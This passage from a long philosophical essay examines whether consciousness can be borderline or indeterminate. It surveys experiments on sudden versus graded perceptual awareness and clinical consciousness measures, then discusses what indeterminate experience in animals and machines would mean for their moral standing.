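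Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an indeterminate number of subjects from an intermediate one. Suppose that a global workspace of size 1,000 produces no subject, one of size 2,000 produces exactly one, and the number rises steadily in between. A workspace of size 1,500 would then produce exactly half a subject, which would be strange but determinate. They claim only that some cases are indeterminate or intermediate, and they find that philosophers resist fractions of a subject more than indeterminacy.

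The objection from imagination applies to both. If Marcel loses the warmth and the taste, he is still a whole subject with fewer experiences, rather than a third of a subject. If the memory of Combray fades to a vague glow, he still has an experience, and when the glow goes, he seems to have none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer, as before, that if there is no one definite thing it is like to be a certain being, nobody can imagine it.

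They also discuss cases between one subject and two. In a thought experiment from Luke Roelofs, somebody joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. It is hard to believe that any one connection turns two subjects into one. In another case, two aliens share a little brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects. If they instead shared a million experiences and differed only in that one saw a green dot and the other a red dot, they would plausibly be a single, slightly disunified subject. If the first arrangement gradually turned into the second, at some stage they would be neither definitely one subject nor definitely two.

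When we try to imagine that stage, we either combine all the experiences in our own minds or keep them apart. But our inability to imagine a situation from a single point of view doesn't show that it is impossible. Marcel may be tasting cake while Odette listens to a piano sonata. Nobody can imagine what it is like to have these two experiences together, because nobody has them together, yet both exist. This makes Schwitzgebel's reply easier to accept when the question is whether there are one or two subjects. It helps less with the snail, because everyone agrees that there are separate minds, but no example of a being between having experience and having none is as uncontroversial.

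The extension also depends on what unifies experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, though they think the sharp boundaries this requires are implausible. They also point out that three claims can't all be true: that nothing fundamental is vague, that the unity of experience is fundamental, and that this unity can be vague. A dualist who accepts the first two must reject the third.

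Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that some beings might find such states familiar. They invent the word "mizzy" for a state between having experience and having none, and "dissy" for experiences that are only partly unified. A creature with nerve cells in its tentacles might remember a dissy experience through a memory that was also spread across several tentacles and only partly unified. If a being's imagination is partly divided too, human imagination is a poor test of what that being could conceive.

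### Concepts that would make such cases thinkable

The arguments from imagination neither show that borderline experience is impossible nor give any reason to believe in it. People who accept it need a theory about what experience depends on, while those who reject it need either a principle such as Simon's or a theory like Goff's or Tye's. Failing to picture the snail's state is not enough to rule it out, although Goff and Tye themselves start partly from the difficulty of conceiving such cases.

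The history of the word "alive" suggests how people might come to find borderline experience conceivable. Biologists found out how organisms grow, use energy and reproduce, and people came to think of being alive as consisting in such processes. It is now easy to understand why a virus, which can reproduce only inside a host's cells, might be a borderline case, even though biologists never taught anyone to imagine what it is like to be half alive.

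A theory of experience could do something similar if it identified a graded property and explained why the clear cases of experience have enough of it. If the property were global broadcasting, scientists could describe exactly how a snail's broadcasting falls short of a dog's. Schwitzgebel thinks a sceptic who worked with such descriptions for long enough might slowly stop feeling the need to know what borderline states are like.

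This would probably work only for people who accepted that experience *is* broadcasting. Someone who thought that broadcasting merely accompanies experience could read the same description and still wonder whether the snail felt anything, so the description wouldn't show them that the snail is a borderline case. How easily people can conceive of borderline experience therefore depends partly on whether they become materialists, as well as on how much they learn about snails.

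Simon also considers Russellian monism, which, like Tye's theory, traces experience to what matter is like in itself. If people had concepts for these inner natures, they might be able to see how experience is built up, and perhaps how it could be only partly built. Simon thinks this is very speculative, but he accepts that it could be an exception to his conclusion.

An everyday word might also help. Schwitzgebel thinks people lack one because borderline states hardly matter to them. Parents want to know whether a child is asleep, but they don't need a word for the few doubtful seconds as the child falls asleep. A word like "mizzy" would not be enough alone, though, because it would only label a state as borderline, and Simon wants a description that shows that it is.

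If people one day talked easily about half-present experience, it could be unclear whether they had discovered something about experience or had begun to use the word differently. Antony regards the change in "alive" since 1750 as a change of concept. Simon thinks people might instead notice that a word they were already using had been vague all along. Only in that case would they have learned that the intuition about the light was mistaken.

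## Whether experience begins suddenly or gradually

Since imagination settles so little, it makes sense to look at what happens when experience starts. It presumably starts at some stage in every human life and again after each dreamless sleep, and scientists can measure what else changes at those times. People who believe in a sharp boundary might hope to find a sudden change, as when an overloaded beam snaps.

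### A dilemma for a sudden onset

Schwitzgebel points out that even water takes time to freeze, and that a snapping beam goes through intermediate stages if you look closely enough. Everything a brain does probably has intermediate stages too. If experience begins instantly, its boundary is sharper than those of the brain processes it depends on. So anyone who thinks borderline experience is impossible in principle has to hold that experience begins instantly, not just very quickly.

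Anyone who thinks experience begins suddenly also has to say what else changes when it does. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. If experience begins in a similar way, memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity should all change together whenever it begins. Schwitzgebel thinks this happens only sometimes.

Experience might instead begin suddenly, while almost nothing else changes. For example, one last connection in a foetus's brain might switch on a rich experience of warmth, pressure and muffled sound, while the foetus moves, learns and responds exactly as it did a second earlier. The experience would then have almost no effects, and scientists could not detect its arrival, because they rely on reports, performance and brain activity. It would also be a problem for people who think that experience *is* information-sharing, since the experience would have changed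 enormously and the information-sharing hardly at all.

Dualists who believe that experience has no physical effects can accept this alternative, but it should trouble everyone else. The Luminous Penny View avoids the dilemma by making the first experience so slight that nobody would expect much else to change with it.

Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden changes in the brain may be common, and even typical when people become aware of something, as Dehaene claims. He argues against the stronger claim that borderline cases *never* occur, which a single gradual onset would refute.

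### Words and digits that people barely see

Psychologists often use the attentional blink to study how something enters experience. People look for two targets in a rapid series of items. They often miss the second target if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, as the review *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) explains. Another method is masking, usually with a second picture that follows the first within 50 milliseconds. With either method, experimenters can show the same thing repeatedly and compare the times people see it with the times they don't.

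Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate on a continuous scale how visible a word was during the attentional blink. People used the scale as if it had only two positions. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all. Some models of the brain predict this, because in them a signal has to reverberate between brain areas before a person consciously perceives anything. A strong enough signal builds up quickly, while a slightly weaker one dies away.

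Del Cul and colleagues (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, found a similar pattern with masked digits. People's visibility ratings exceeded a quarter of the scale on only 0.3 per cent of trials when no digit appeared, compared with 97.4 per cent at the longest delay between digit and mask. As the delay increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, people went from mostly missing the digit to mostly seeing it.

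This steep rise could occur whether seeing is all-or-none or graded. Suppose people say they saw the digit on half the trials at some delay. They may have seen it clearly on those trials and not at all on the others, or they may have seen it dimly every time and called it "seen" half the time. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the ratings from single trials. Del Cul and colleagues found that, at intermediate delays, ratings clustered at zero and at the top of the scale, with few around the 25 per cent mark, which supports the all-or-none view.

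Brain recordings during the attentional blink also suggest a sudden change. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) presents recordings he published with Claire Sergent and Sylvain Baillet in 2005. Early activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain, about 96 and 180 milliseconds after the target, was the same whether or not people saw the target. At about 270 milliseconds, the recordings for seen and unseen targets suddenly diverged, and the later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, were all-or-none. However, Schwitzgebel cites the same 2005 study as evidence that brain activity is sometimes intermediate. Both could be right, because some waves may be all-or-none while others are not.

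Even a sharp split doesn't settle which event starts the experience. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik traces what happens when someone steps on a tack. Signals travel up the leg, sensory areas register damage, this information spreads through the brain, the person realises that her foot hurts, and she shouts. On the global workspace theory, the pain begins when the information spreads. On a higher-order theory it may begin with the realisation, and someone who thinks experience requires speech would put it later still. Tomasik finds no step at which the neurons start doing something out of the ordinary. He adds that a single neuron also either fires or doesn't, and affects other neurons when it does. Hardly anyone thinks experience begins whenever a neuron fires, so a sudden event that affects other parts of the brain is not enough to start an experience.

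### Ratings in the middle of the scale

Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different ways of asking people what they saw. Someone who glimpses part of a word may not know where to mark that experience on an unlabelled line, and may choose one end. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Overgaard helped to develop, gives people four options: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience".

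*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists experiments with both results.

| What people tried to see | Ratings in the middle of the scale |
|---|---|
| Words during the attentional blink, first study | Mostly absent |
| Words during the attentional blink, follow-up study | Present |
| Characters during the attentional blink | Present |
| Masked digits | Mostly absent |
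| Masked words | Present |
| Masked geometrical shapes | Present |
| Moving dots | Present |
| Faint striped patterns | Present |

Sergent and Dehaene themselves reported the result for masked words. Masking and the attentional blink have each produced both patterns, so the choice between these two methods can't explain the difference.

How people spread their attention may partly explain whether experience begins suddenly or gradually. The experiments in *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink* asked people to reproduce what they had seen rather than rate how visible it was. When the first target made them attend to more than one location, they often had partial knowledge of the second target and gave answers close to the right one. When they attended to a single location, they showed no sign of partial knowledge. Perhaps neither sudden nor gradual onset describes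 all of vision, and Windey and Cleeremans (2015) also allow for both in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*.

### Errors on a colour wheel

Some experimenters study people's mistakes instead of using visibility ratings. They show a coloured target and ask people to pick its colour from a wheel. If people either see a target or miss it completely, their answers should be a mixture of fairly accurate choices and guesses spread evenly around the wheel. Experimenters can then use the pattern of errors to estimate how often people guessed and how precise their other answers were. Asplund and colleagues (2014), in *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception*, found that changing the delay between two targets changed how likely people were to see the second one, but not how precisely they saw it, and concluded that awareness is all-or-none.

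In *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023) explain the same errors without assuming that people ever miss a target completely. In their model, each colour *x* on the wheel produces a signal of strength *d′f(x)*, plus random noise, and the person reports the colour with the strongest signal. Here *f(x)* is how similar *x* looks to the target, and *d′* is how strongly the person's visual system registered the target.

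The similarity function *f* falls steeply near the target and then levels off, so a colour 5 degrees away looks much more like the target than one 35 degrees away, but colours 120 and 150 degrees away look about equally different from it. If *d′* is low, noise will often make a distant colour produce the strongest signal, and all distant colours are about equally likely to do so. The answers then look like guesses, although the target still had some effect on every trial.

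Cohen and colleagues compared the two models on data from 112 adults, 97 from earlier studies, including Asplund's, and 15 from a new masking experiment. The model in which only *d′* varies did better, even on data that other researchers had used to support all-or-none awareness. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* raises another problem for Asplund's conclusion. Even when the targets were so far apart that the first should hardly have interfered with the second, the estimated imprecision was close to the highest value such estimates reach. A weaker signal could therefore show up only as more apparent guessing.

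These objections undermine one argument for all-or-none awareness, but they don't show that experience is graded. Cohen and colleagues take *d′* to measure the strength of a conscious percept. But a brain could register colours in a graded way and produce an experience only when the signal exceeds a certain strength. Below that strength, people would do slightly better than chance without experiencing the colour, much as people with blindsight do.

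*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five studies in which some people said they had not noticed an object while attending to something else. As a group, these people still did better than chance on questions about its location, colour or shape. They also tended to be cautious about saying they had noticed anything. The paper presents these results as support for a graded view of consciousness. But a group can do better than chance because a few members definitely saw the object and were too cautious to say so, and others may have used information they never experienced.

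### Entering an experience and having one

When people choose "brief glimpse", they may have had a partial experience of the picture, or a full experience of something indistinct. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* concludes that current methods cannot tell these apart. As with the speckled hen, a vague picture can be definitely present in someone's experience, so ratings in the middle of the scale don't establish that anyone had a borderline experience.

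All-or-none ratings also would not establish a sharp boundary between beings that have experience and beings that don't. Everyone in these experiments is awake, and a participant who misses the digit still sees the screen and feels the chair. The experiments test how one more item enters a person's existing experience, and they don't show how anyone comes to have experience at all. In adults, signals might spread through the workspace suddenly even if the workspace itself develops gradually before and after birth.

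The experiments could still help explain why borderline experience seems so strange to adults. If most things enter adult experience suddenly, adults will have had few borderline experiences, whether or not foetuses and snails have them.

### A test for unresponsive patients

The perturbational complexity index bears more directly on whether there is any experience at all. Researchers use it to assess patients who can't say whether they are conscious. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how a magnetic pulse stimulates part of the cortex and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. A computer turns the recording into a table of ones and zeros that shows which areas responded at which moments, then compresses the table as it would a file. The index is low if the response stays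 local or is the same everywhere, because the table compresses well, and high if the response spreads and differs from area to area, which makes the table harder to compress.

In the original work by Casali and colleagues, the index ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 in patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no signs of awareness. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients, who show slight or inconsistent signs. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a cut-off at 0.31 by testing 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been having experiences. The cut-off sorted all of them correctly and identified 94.7 per cent of a separate group of minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reported a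 similar figure, 92 per cent.

These are good results for doctors and families, but a cut-off can sort people well without marking a boundary in nature. A line at 140 centimetres would separate a class of five-year-olds from their teachers without a mistake, but only because the room contains no twelve-year-olds. It wouldn't show that adulthood begins at that height. Similarly, Casarotto and colleagues needed people whose state was clear so that they could check the index against their reports, and a sample of clear cases can't show whether there are unclear ones. The value of 0.31 also depends partly on technical choices, such as how to decide whether an area has responded.

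Computer simulations show how much such measurements can overlap. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) used models of individual brains and disturbed 90 places in each model, one at a time. On the simulations' scale, the average was 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive patients, with standard deviations between 22 and 28. These values do not fall into separate groups. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a random value from a healthy person would be higher than one from an unresponsive patient only about 65 per cent of the time. Each value comes from a single place in a simulated brain, so the overlap does not mean that the real test sorts patients badly.

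### Sleep, anaesthesia and early development

The most obvious changes in a sleeper's brain don't reliably mark the beginning or end of experience. When a sleeper wakes, the eyes open, the brain's electrical rhythms change, long-term memory works better and yesterday's plans come back. This looks like a sudden onset of experience, but as Schwitzgebel points out, waking is often a change from one kind of experience to another, because people have experiences when they dream. The start of rapid-eye-movement sleep, when people have longer and more story-like dreams, isn't the boundary either, since people also report dreams when woken from other stages. Sleep may also include experiences that are not dreams.

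Similarly, a patient under general anaesthesia who doesn't respond may still be having experiences, so her experience need not end when she stops answering the anaesthetist. Schwitzgebel cites research in which some properties of brain networks changed abruptly under anaesthesia while others changed at different times. He concludes that the evidence doesn't show a sharp, coordinated change in every case. These measurements don't support the view that each stage of sleep and anaesthesia either definitely includes experience or definitely doesn't, though someone could still hold it.

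Schwitzgebel sees no evidence of a day on which a foetus or baby begins to behave quite differently and its brain activity changes to match, as might happen if experience began suddenly. He adds that even birth takes time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from adults, because foetuses and newborn babies can't report anything, and one mechanism might switch on without much immediate effect on behaviour. Someone who believes experience begins suddenly could look for an all-or-none brain wave like Dehaene's that is absent one week and present the next. But to conclude that experience began with the wave, they would first have to show that experience requires it, and the evidence for that comes mostly from adults who can report what they see.

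Schwitzgebel thinks animals' capacities form something close to a continuum. Animals don't seem to divide neatly into those with all the signs of experience and those with none. If biologists found that the components of unlimited associative learning nearly always occur together, there would be more of a gap between species than he expects. Birch and colleagues still expect borderline cases within that gap.

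### Partial broadcasts in artificial systems

Schwitzgebel argues in a 2026 blog post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, that if the adult human brain does tend to broadcast information either widely or hardly at all, this may be a peculiarity of its design. On Dehaene's version of the global workspace theory, someone absorbed in a book doesn't experience the faint honk of a distant car until she attends to it and the signal "ignites" across the whole workspace.

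Engineers don't have to build machines that broadcast each signal either to every system or to none. A robot might send information about obstacles to the systems that control its legs but not to those that control its speech, or it might have several workspaces that only partly overlap. Suppose one robot has ten systems that could use a signal, and the signal reaches all ten at full strength or none of them. That robot would have no borderline broadcasts. In a second robot, the signal might reach four systems strongly and two more weakly, and disappear before reaching the others. If experience is broadcasting, there may be no fact about whether the second robot experienced anything.

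Schwitzgebel compares ignition in humans to basketball, where it is usually clear whether the ball has gone through the hoop. Unclear cases are rare because of the hoop's design, and a different design might make them common. He doesn't claim that any existing machine has experience, and he allows that the global workspace theory may be wrong. But he thinks that most other theories, with the exception of integrated information theory, make partial cases at least as easy to accept.

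He also suggests that people might often have borderline experiences without noticing. Memory and introspection may remove the ambiguity, so that someone who half-experienced the honk later remembers either hearing it or not hearing it. The all-or-none reports would then be less informative, but this suggestion would be hard to test because experimenters depend on the same reports.

### Evidence for a sudden onset

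Evidence for a sudden onset could come from several measures changing together. Suppose researchers slowly reduced the dose of an anaesthetic, and at a certain dose the complexity index, the late brain waves, memory and responses to questions all jumped at once. Suppose too that near this dose, patients switched back and forth between two states and never stayed in between. If the same happened with different drugs and during natural sleep, and if feedback in the brain explained why the middle states were unstable, there would be a good case that human experience normally starts suddenly. A similar jump in foetal development would matter even more, because it would concern when a human first has experience.

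Even then, borderline states might occur for a few milliseconds during each jump. Every instrument has limited precision, so no measurement could rule them out. A jump in human brains also couldn't show that snails or robots have no borderline states if their brains or circuits lack the feedback that causes the jump.

Evidence of gradual change in the brain would not settle the matter either. If every property of the brain changed smoothly as a patient woke, a materialist would have good reason to expect borderline experience. A dualist who believes in a basic law with an exact trigger could accept the same measurements and still hold that the patient's experience began at one precise point in the process.

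## What the dispute changes about how beings should be treated

The case against a cook who put live prawns on a hot plate depended on whether prawns feel pain, because it is hard to see how anyone could be cruel to an animal that feels nothing. Many philosophers go further and hold that a being must have experience to have moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. If they are right, and there is no fact about whether prawns have experience, there is also no fact about whether prawns have moral standing.

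### Lee on who can fare well or badly

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) defends one version of this view. He calls anything that can fare well or badly a welfare subject, and argues that being a welfare subject is the same thing as being conscious. He adds that nearly everyone thinks being a welfare subject is enough for moral standing.

He points out that it sounds odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether someone is doing better than McDonald's. People say sunlight is good for a plant, but they also say alcohol is bad for the liver. Anyone who thinks plants are welfare subjects and livers are not has to explain the difference. They can't just say that plants are organisms, because a machine that felt pain would be a welfare subject without being an organism, and bacteria are organisms but probably not welfare subjects.

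According to Lee, any degree of consciousness above zero is enough to make a being a welfare subject. He tests this on an imaginary being called Zero that can experience only grey and has no pleasures, pains, desires or knowledge. Some would say that Zero isn't a welfare subject, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Lee replies that Zero has a welfare level of zero, just as a photon has a charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all.

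A being with a welfare level of zero affects an average, while a thing with no welfare level does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine animals each have a welfare level of 10. Adding a being whose level is zero lowers the average to 9, but adding a pebble leaves it at 10 because a pebble has no welfare level. Now suppose we instead add a snail that is a borderline case of having experience, and whose level would be zero if it had experience. Then there is no fact about whether the average is 9 or 10.

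Lee wants a single property that makes something a welfare subject, rather than a list of unrelated ones. If "conscious" names a loose cluster of capabilities, as Sloman thinks, consciousness may not be that property. Other philosophers deny that moral standing requires experience or welfare. Mogensen, in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it is not a welfare subject. If so, an autonomous machine might matter morally even if nothing could go well or badly for it.

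### Birch on materialism and animals

Lee takes no position on what experience is. Birch (2022) asks what would follow for animals if materialists such as Papineau were right about it. He starts from the principle that interests that register in a being's experience deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but has no experience. He hopes people with different moral theories can accept this principle, including those who think plants have some moral standing.

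In Birch's view, experience alone does not give a being higher priority, so an animal that experienced only a slight brightness would probably have no stronger claim than one that experienced nothing. A being usually experiences its interests through feeling good or bad, but Birch also discusses a "philosophical Vulcan", a rational being that consciously perceives and thinks but feels no pleasure or pain. It would be wrong to destroy such a being for no reason, which Birch explains by saying that it is conscious of its plans succeeding or failing.

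Many animals clearly treat some things as bad for them. In an experiment by Crook, pygmy octopuses groomed the spot where they had been injected with acid, and stopped after a local anaesthetic. They came to avoid the chamber where they had received the acid and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic. This leaves open whether they felt anything, because a learning algorithm also represents some outcomes as better than others, and most people assume it feels nothing.

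Birch isn't very worried about the kind of blurred edges Schwitzgebel describes. While the layered cortex of mammals was evolving, some animals probably had a cortex that was only partly layered, but all living mammals definitely have a layered cortex. Similarly, if experience is a natural kind, most animals should fall clearly on one side of the boundary or the other. Birch calls this mild indeterminacy.

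Birch is much more worried about Papineau's claim that nothing settles which of several properties "experience" refers to. He considers two candidates: a function, such as making information available through a global workspace, and the mechanism in the cortex that performs this function in humans. Birds, fish, octopuses and insects may have the function, but they probably lack the mechanism. If the word could refer to either, there may be no fact about whether any of these animals has experience.

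The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested a way to choose between such candidates. People use the concept of experience to make successful predictions, for example that someone who consciously sees a thing will probably remember seeing it, and the concept may refer to whichever property explains their success. Birch doubts that this helps, because a psychologist can explain the memory by the function and a neuroscientist can explain it equally well by the mechanism. Predictions about insects or robots might help decide between the two, but nobody could count those predictions as successful without first assuming that experience is the function.

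Birch concludes that, on this kind of materialism, there is no fact about whether the interests of many non-mammals deserve the higher priority. Dualists don't face the problem in this form because they think the concept refers to a special property, but they still have to find out which animals have it.

### Four rules for acting without a fact

Farmers, cooks and legislators have to treat animals in some way even if there is no fact about the animals' experience. Birch considers four rules for animals that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not:

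1. Treat the animal either as conscious or as not conscious, but stay consistent with that choice afterwards.
2. Treat it as conscious whenever it might suffer, exactly like an animal that is definitely conscious.
3. Treat it as conscious whenever it might suffer, but always put the interests of definitely conscious animals first.
4. Do the same, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight instead of absolute priority.

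The first rule adapts a proposal by the philosopher Robert Williams. Someone who decides that a chicken doesn't count because it lacks the human mechanism must then treat fish, octopuses and robots in the same way. Birch finds it disturbing that so much could depend on one arbitrary choice.

He imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to reflect on its own mind and on ethics. It is indeterminate whether the bird's concept of experience refers to the shared function or to the mechanism in its own brain. Under the first rule, the bird may choose the mechanism and treat human beings as if they felt nothing.

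The second rule avoids this result, but it ignores the difference between definite and indeterminate cases. Suppose someone can save only one of two animals from torture, one that is definitely conscious and one that is an indeterminate case. It seems they should save the first, but the rule gives them no reason to. The third and fourth rules do give a reason, but they also favour animals that share our neural mechanism just because they share it. The bird could use the same rules to put birds before humans. The fourth rule also requires a number for the extra weight, and any choice seems arbitrary.

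The bird example may support the second rule more strongly than Birch allows. If the bird would be wrong to discount human suffering because of how human neurons work, humans would seem to be wrong to discount the bird's suffering because of how its neurons work. That is a moral reason to base protection on whether an animal has the function, even if the word "experience" is neutral between the two rules. A drawback is that the rescuer in the torture case would need some other reason to prefer the first animal, such as evidence that it would suffer more.

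Birch thinks these problems may, at most, be a reason to hope that some view other than materialism is true. He doesn't claim that they refute materialism, since it would be wishful thinking to reject a view because its consequences are bleak.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy in an invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a protection for some animal costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 10 if the animal has experience, and nothing if it doesn't. For someone who thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the animal has experience, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3. That is more than the cost, so the protection is worth having.

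This calculation makes sense if there is a fact about whether the animal has experience and the person doesn't know it. If they faced the same choice for 1,000 unrelated kinds of animal, each with an independent 0.3 probability of having experience, they could expect about 300 of the protections to do some good. The calculation also makes sense for epistemicists, who think there is a fact that nobody could ever know. But if there is no such fact, 0.3 isn't the probability of anything. If all 1,000 kinds of animal were like this, there would be no number of useful protections to estimate.

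One option is to weight the benefit by the share of permissible precisifications on which the animal has experience. If it has experience on three out of ten, the weighted benefit is again 3. Birch's suggestion that we might treat indeterminacy like uncertainty is similar. But the share depends on how people count the precisifications. The octopus in the earlier example had experience on only one of the three candidates, the global workspace, so the weighted benefit is about 3.3. If a theorist divided the cortical candidate into 20 slightly different versions, the octopus would have experience on only one of 22, and the weighted benefit would fall to about 0.45, which is less than the cost, even though the octopus had not changed.

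Another option is to give the animal partial standing, so that its interests count for, say, three tenths of what they otherwise would. This is close to Birch's fourth rule and has the same problem of choosing the fraction. It also fits badly with supervaluationism. On every precisification the protection brings a benefit of either 10 or 0, so "the benefit is 3" is false on all of them. Partial standing is easier to defend if some animals have an intermediate amount of whatever matters. The octopus doesn't, because it has a full workspace and no cortex.

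People could also treat where to draw the line as their own choice. Protecting the animal then brings a net gain of 9 if they include it and wastes 1 unit if they exclude it. But the people who draw the line may be the ones who would bear the burden of protection. Requiring them to be consistent limits this only a little, since someone who wants to boil lobsters can make a mammalian cortex the requirement from the start and never change it.

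People are also unsure whether there is a fact about the animal's experience. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.2 that the animal definitely has experience, 0.3 that it definitely lacks it, and 0.5 that there is no fact either way. The first possibility alone contributes an expected benefit of 2, which is enough to justify the protection even if indeterminate cases count for nothing. If the first probability were only 0.05, that expected benefit would be 0.5, and the decision would depend on how much weight indeterminate cases deserve.

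### Muehlhauser's probabilities

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* to advise the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, on which animals to help. He assumed that the boundary of consciousness is "fuzzy", but he still gave two sets of probabilities, one for consciousness, which he defined by examples, and one for consciousness of a kind he intuitively cares about morally.

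| Being | Probability that it is conscious | Probability that it is conscious in a way he cares about |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | under 5% | under 5% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |

Muehlhauser admits that the numbers are "made-up" and that it may seem silly to give them for a concept with such unclear edges. He gives them partly because people already act as if they had such probabilities, for example by treating fish differently from rocks, and partly because exact numbers are easier to dispute. He also says he would bet, at odds of 100 to 1, that leading scientists will conclude within 40 years that at least one species of fish is conscious. The bet ties the probability to a definite outcome, but that outcome is what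 scientists conclude, and they could reach a conclusion by settling on a definition.

The second set of numbers is mostly higher because Muehlhauser expects the kind of consciousness he cares about to be slightly broader than the kind the examples define. The difference can change decisions about simple animals. If the invented example were about protecting Gazami crabs, the expected benefit would be 0.7 on the first set and 2 on the second, so the protection would be worth providing only on the second. Muehlhauser says he is "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on such probabilities. He also warns that even if crabs are conscious, their interests may deserve far less weight than those of most mammals.

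He expects that science will eventually replace the concept of consciousness with more detailed concepts, and that people can then ask which of the features those concepts describe matter morally. Until then, he refuses to define consciousness as whatever he cares about, because this would mix a scientific question with a moral one.

### Tomasik on the line as a moral choice

Tomasik adopts the kind of definition Muehlhauser rejects. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he defines a "conscious emotion" as a physical process that he cares about morally. He says it is "up to us" whether insects suffer, because people first have to decide which processes count, such as an insect's brain modelling its own painful signals. Whether insects have those processes is then an ordinary scientific question. He compares consciousness to justice. People can measure how just a society is once they agree on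 a definition, but they also argue about the definition.

A friend of Tomasik's objected that it seems arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. Tomasik agrees that it is arbitrary, but thinks all caring is. He argues that even if physicists discovered a special "pain particle", people would still have to decide whether to care about it. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* adds that people may change their minds about which beings can suffer as they think more about how minds resemble each other.

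People who believe in a definite answer reply that a being's pain can't depend on where anyone draws a line. If a lobster is in agony in boiling water, defining "conscious" to exclude lobsters does nothing to relieve it. Mannino makes a related point in his exchange with Tomasik. If someone called a person's pain behaviour "pleasure behaviour", that person wouldn't accept that the two of them were merely using words differently. Tomasik answers that words like "pain" carry moral meaning, so people who disagree about them are disagreeing about how to respond to the behaviour. Without the moral question, he thinks, they would only be arguing about words.

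Tomasik can also agree that the cook's decision changes nothing in the lobster, and so can Papineau, who takes the same view of the silicon double. The reply depends on there being a further fact about whether the lobster feels anything, which both of them deny.

The reply is more effective against Tomasik's definition. People ordinarily think they should care about the lobster *because* it is in pain. If being in pain partly consists in being something they care about, the pain can't be their reason for caring. The definition also refers to what the speaker cares about, so a cook who didn't care about lobsters could truthfully say that they have no conscious emotions. Tomasik could still call the cook callous, but he couldn't say the cook was wrong about whether lobsters suffer.
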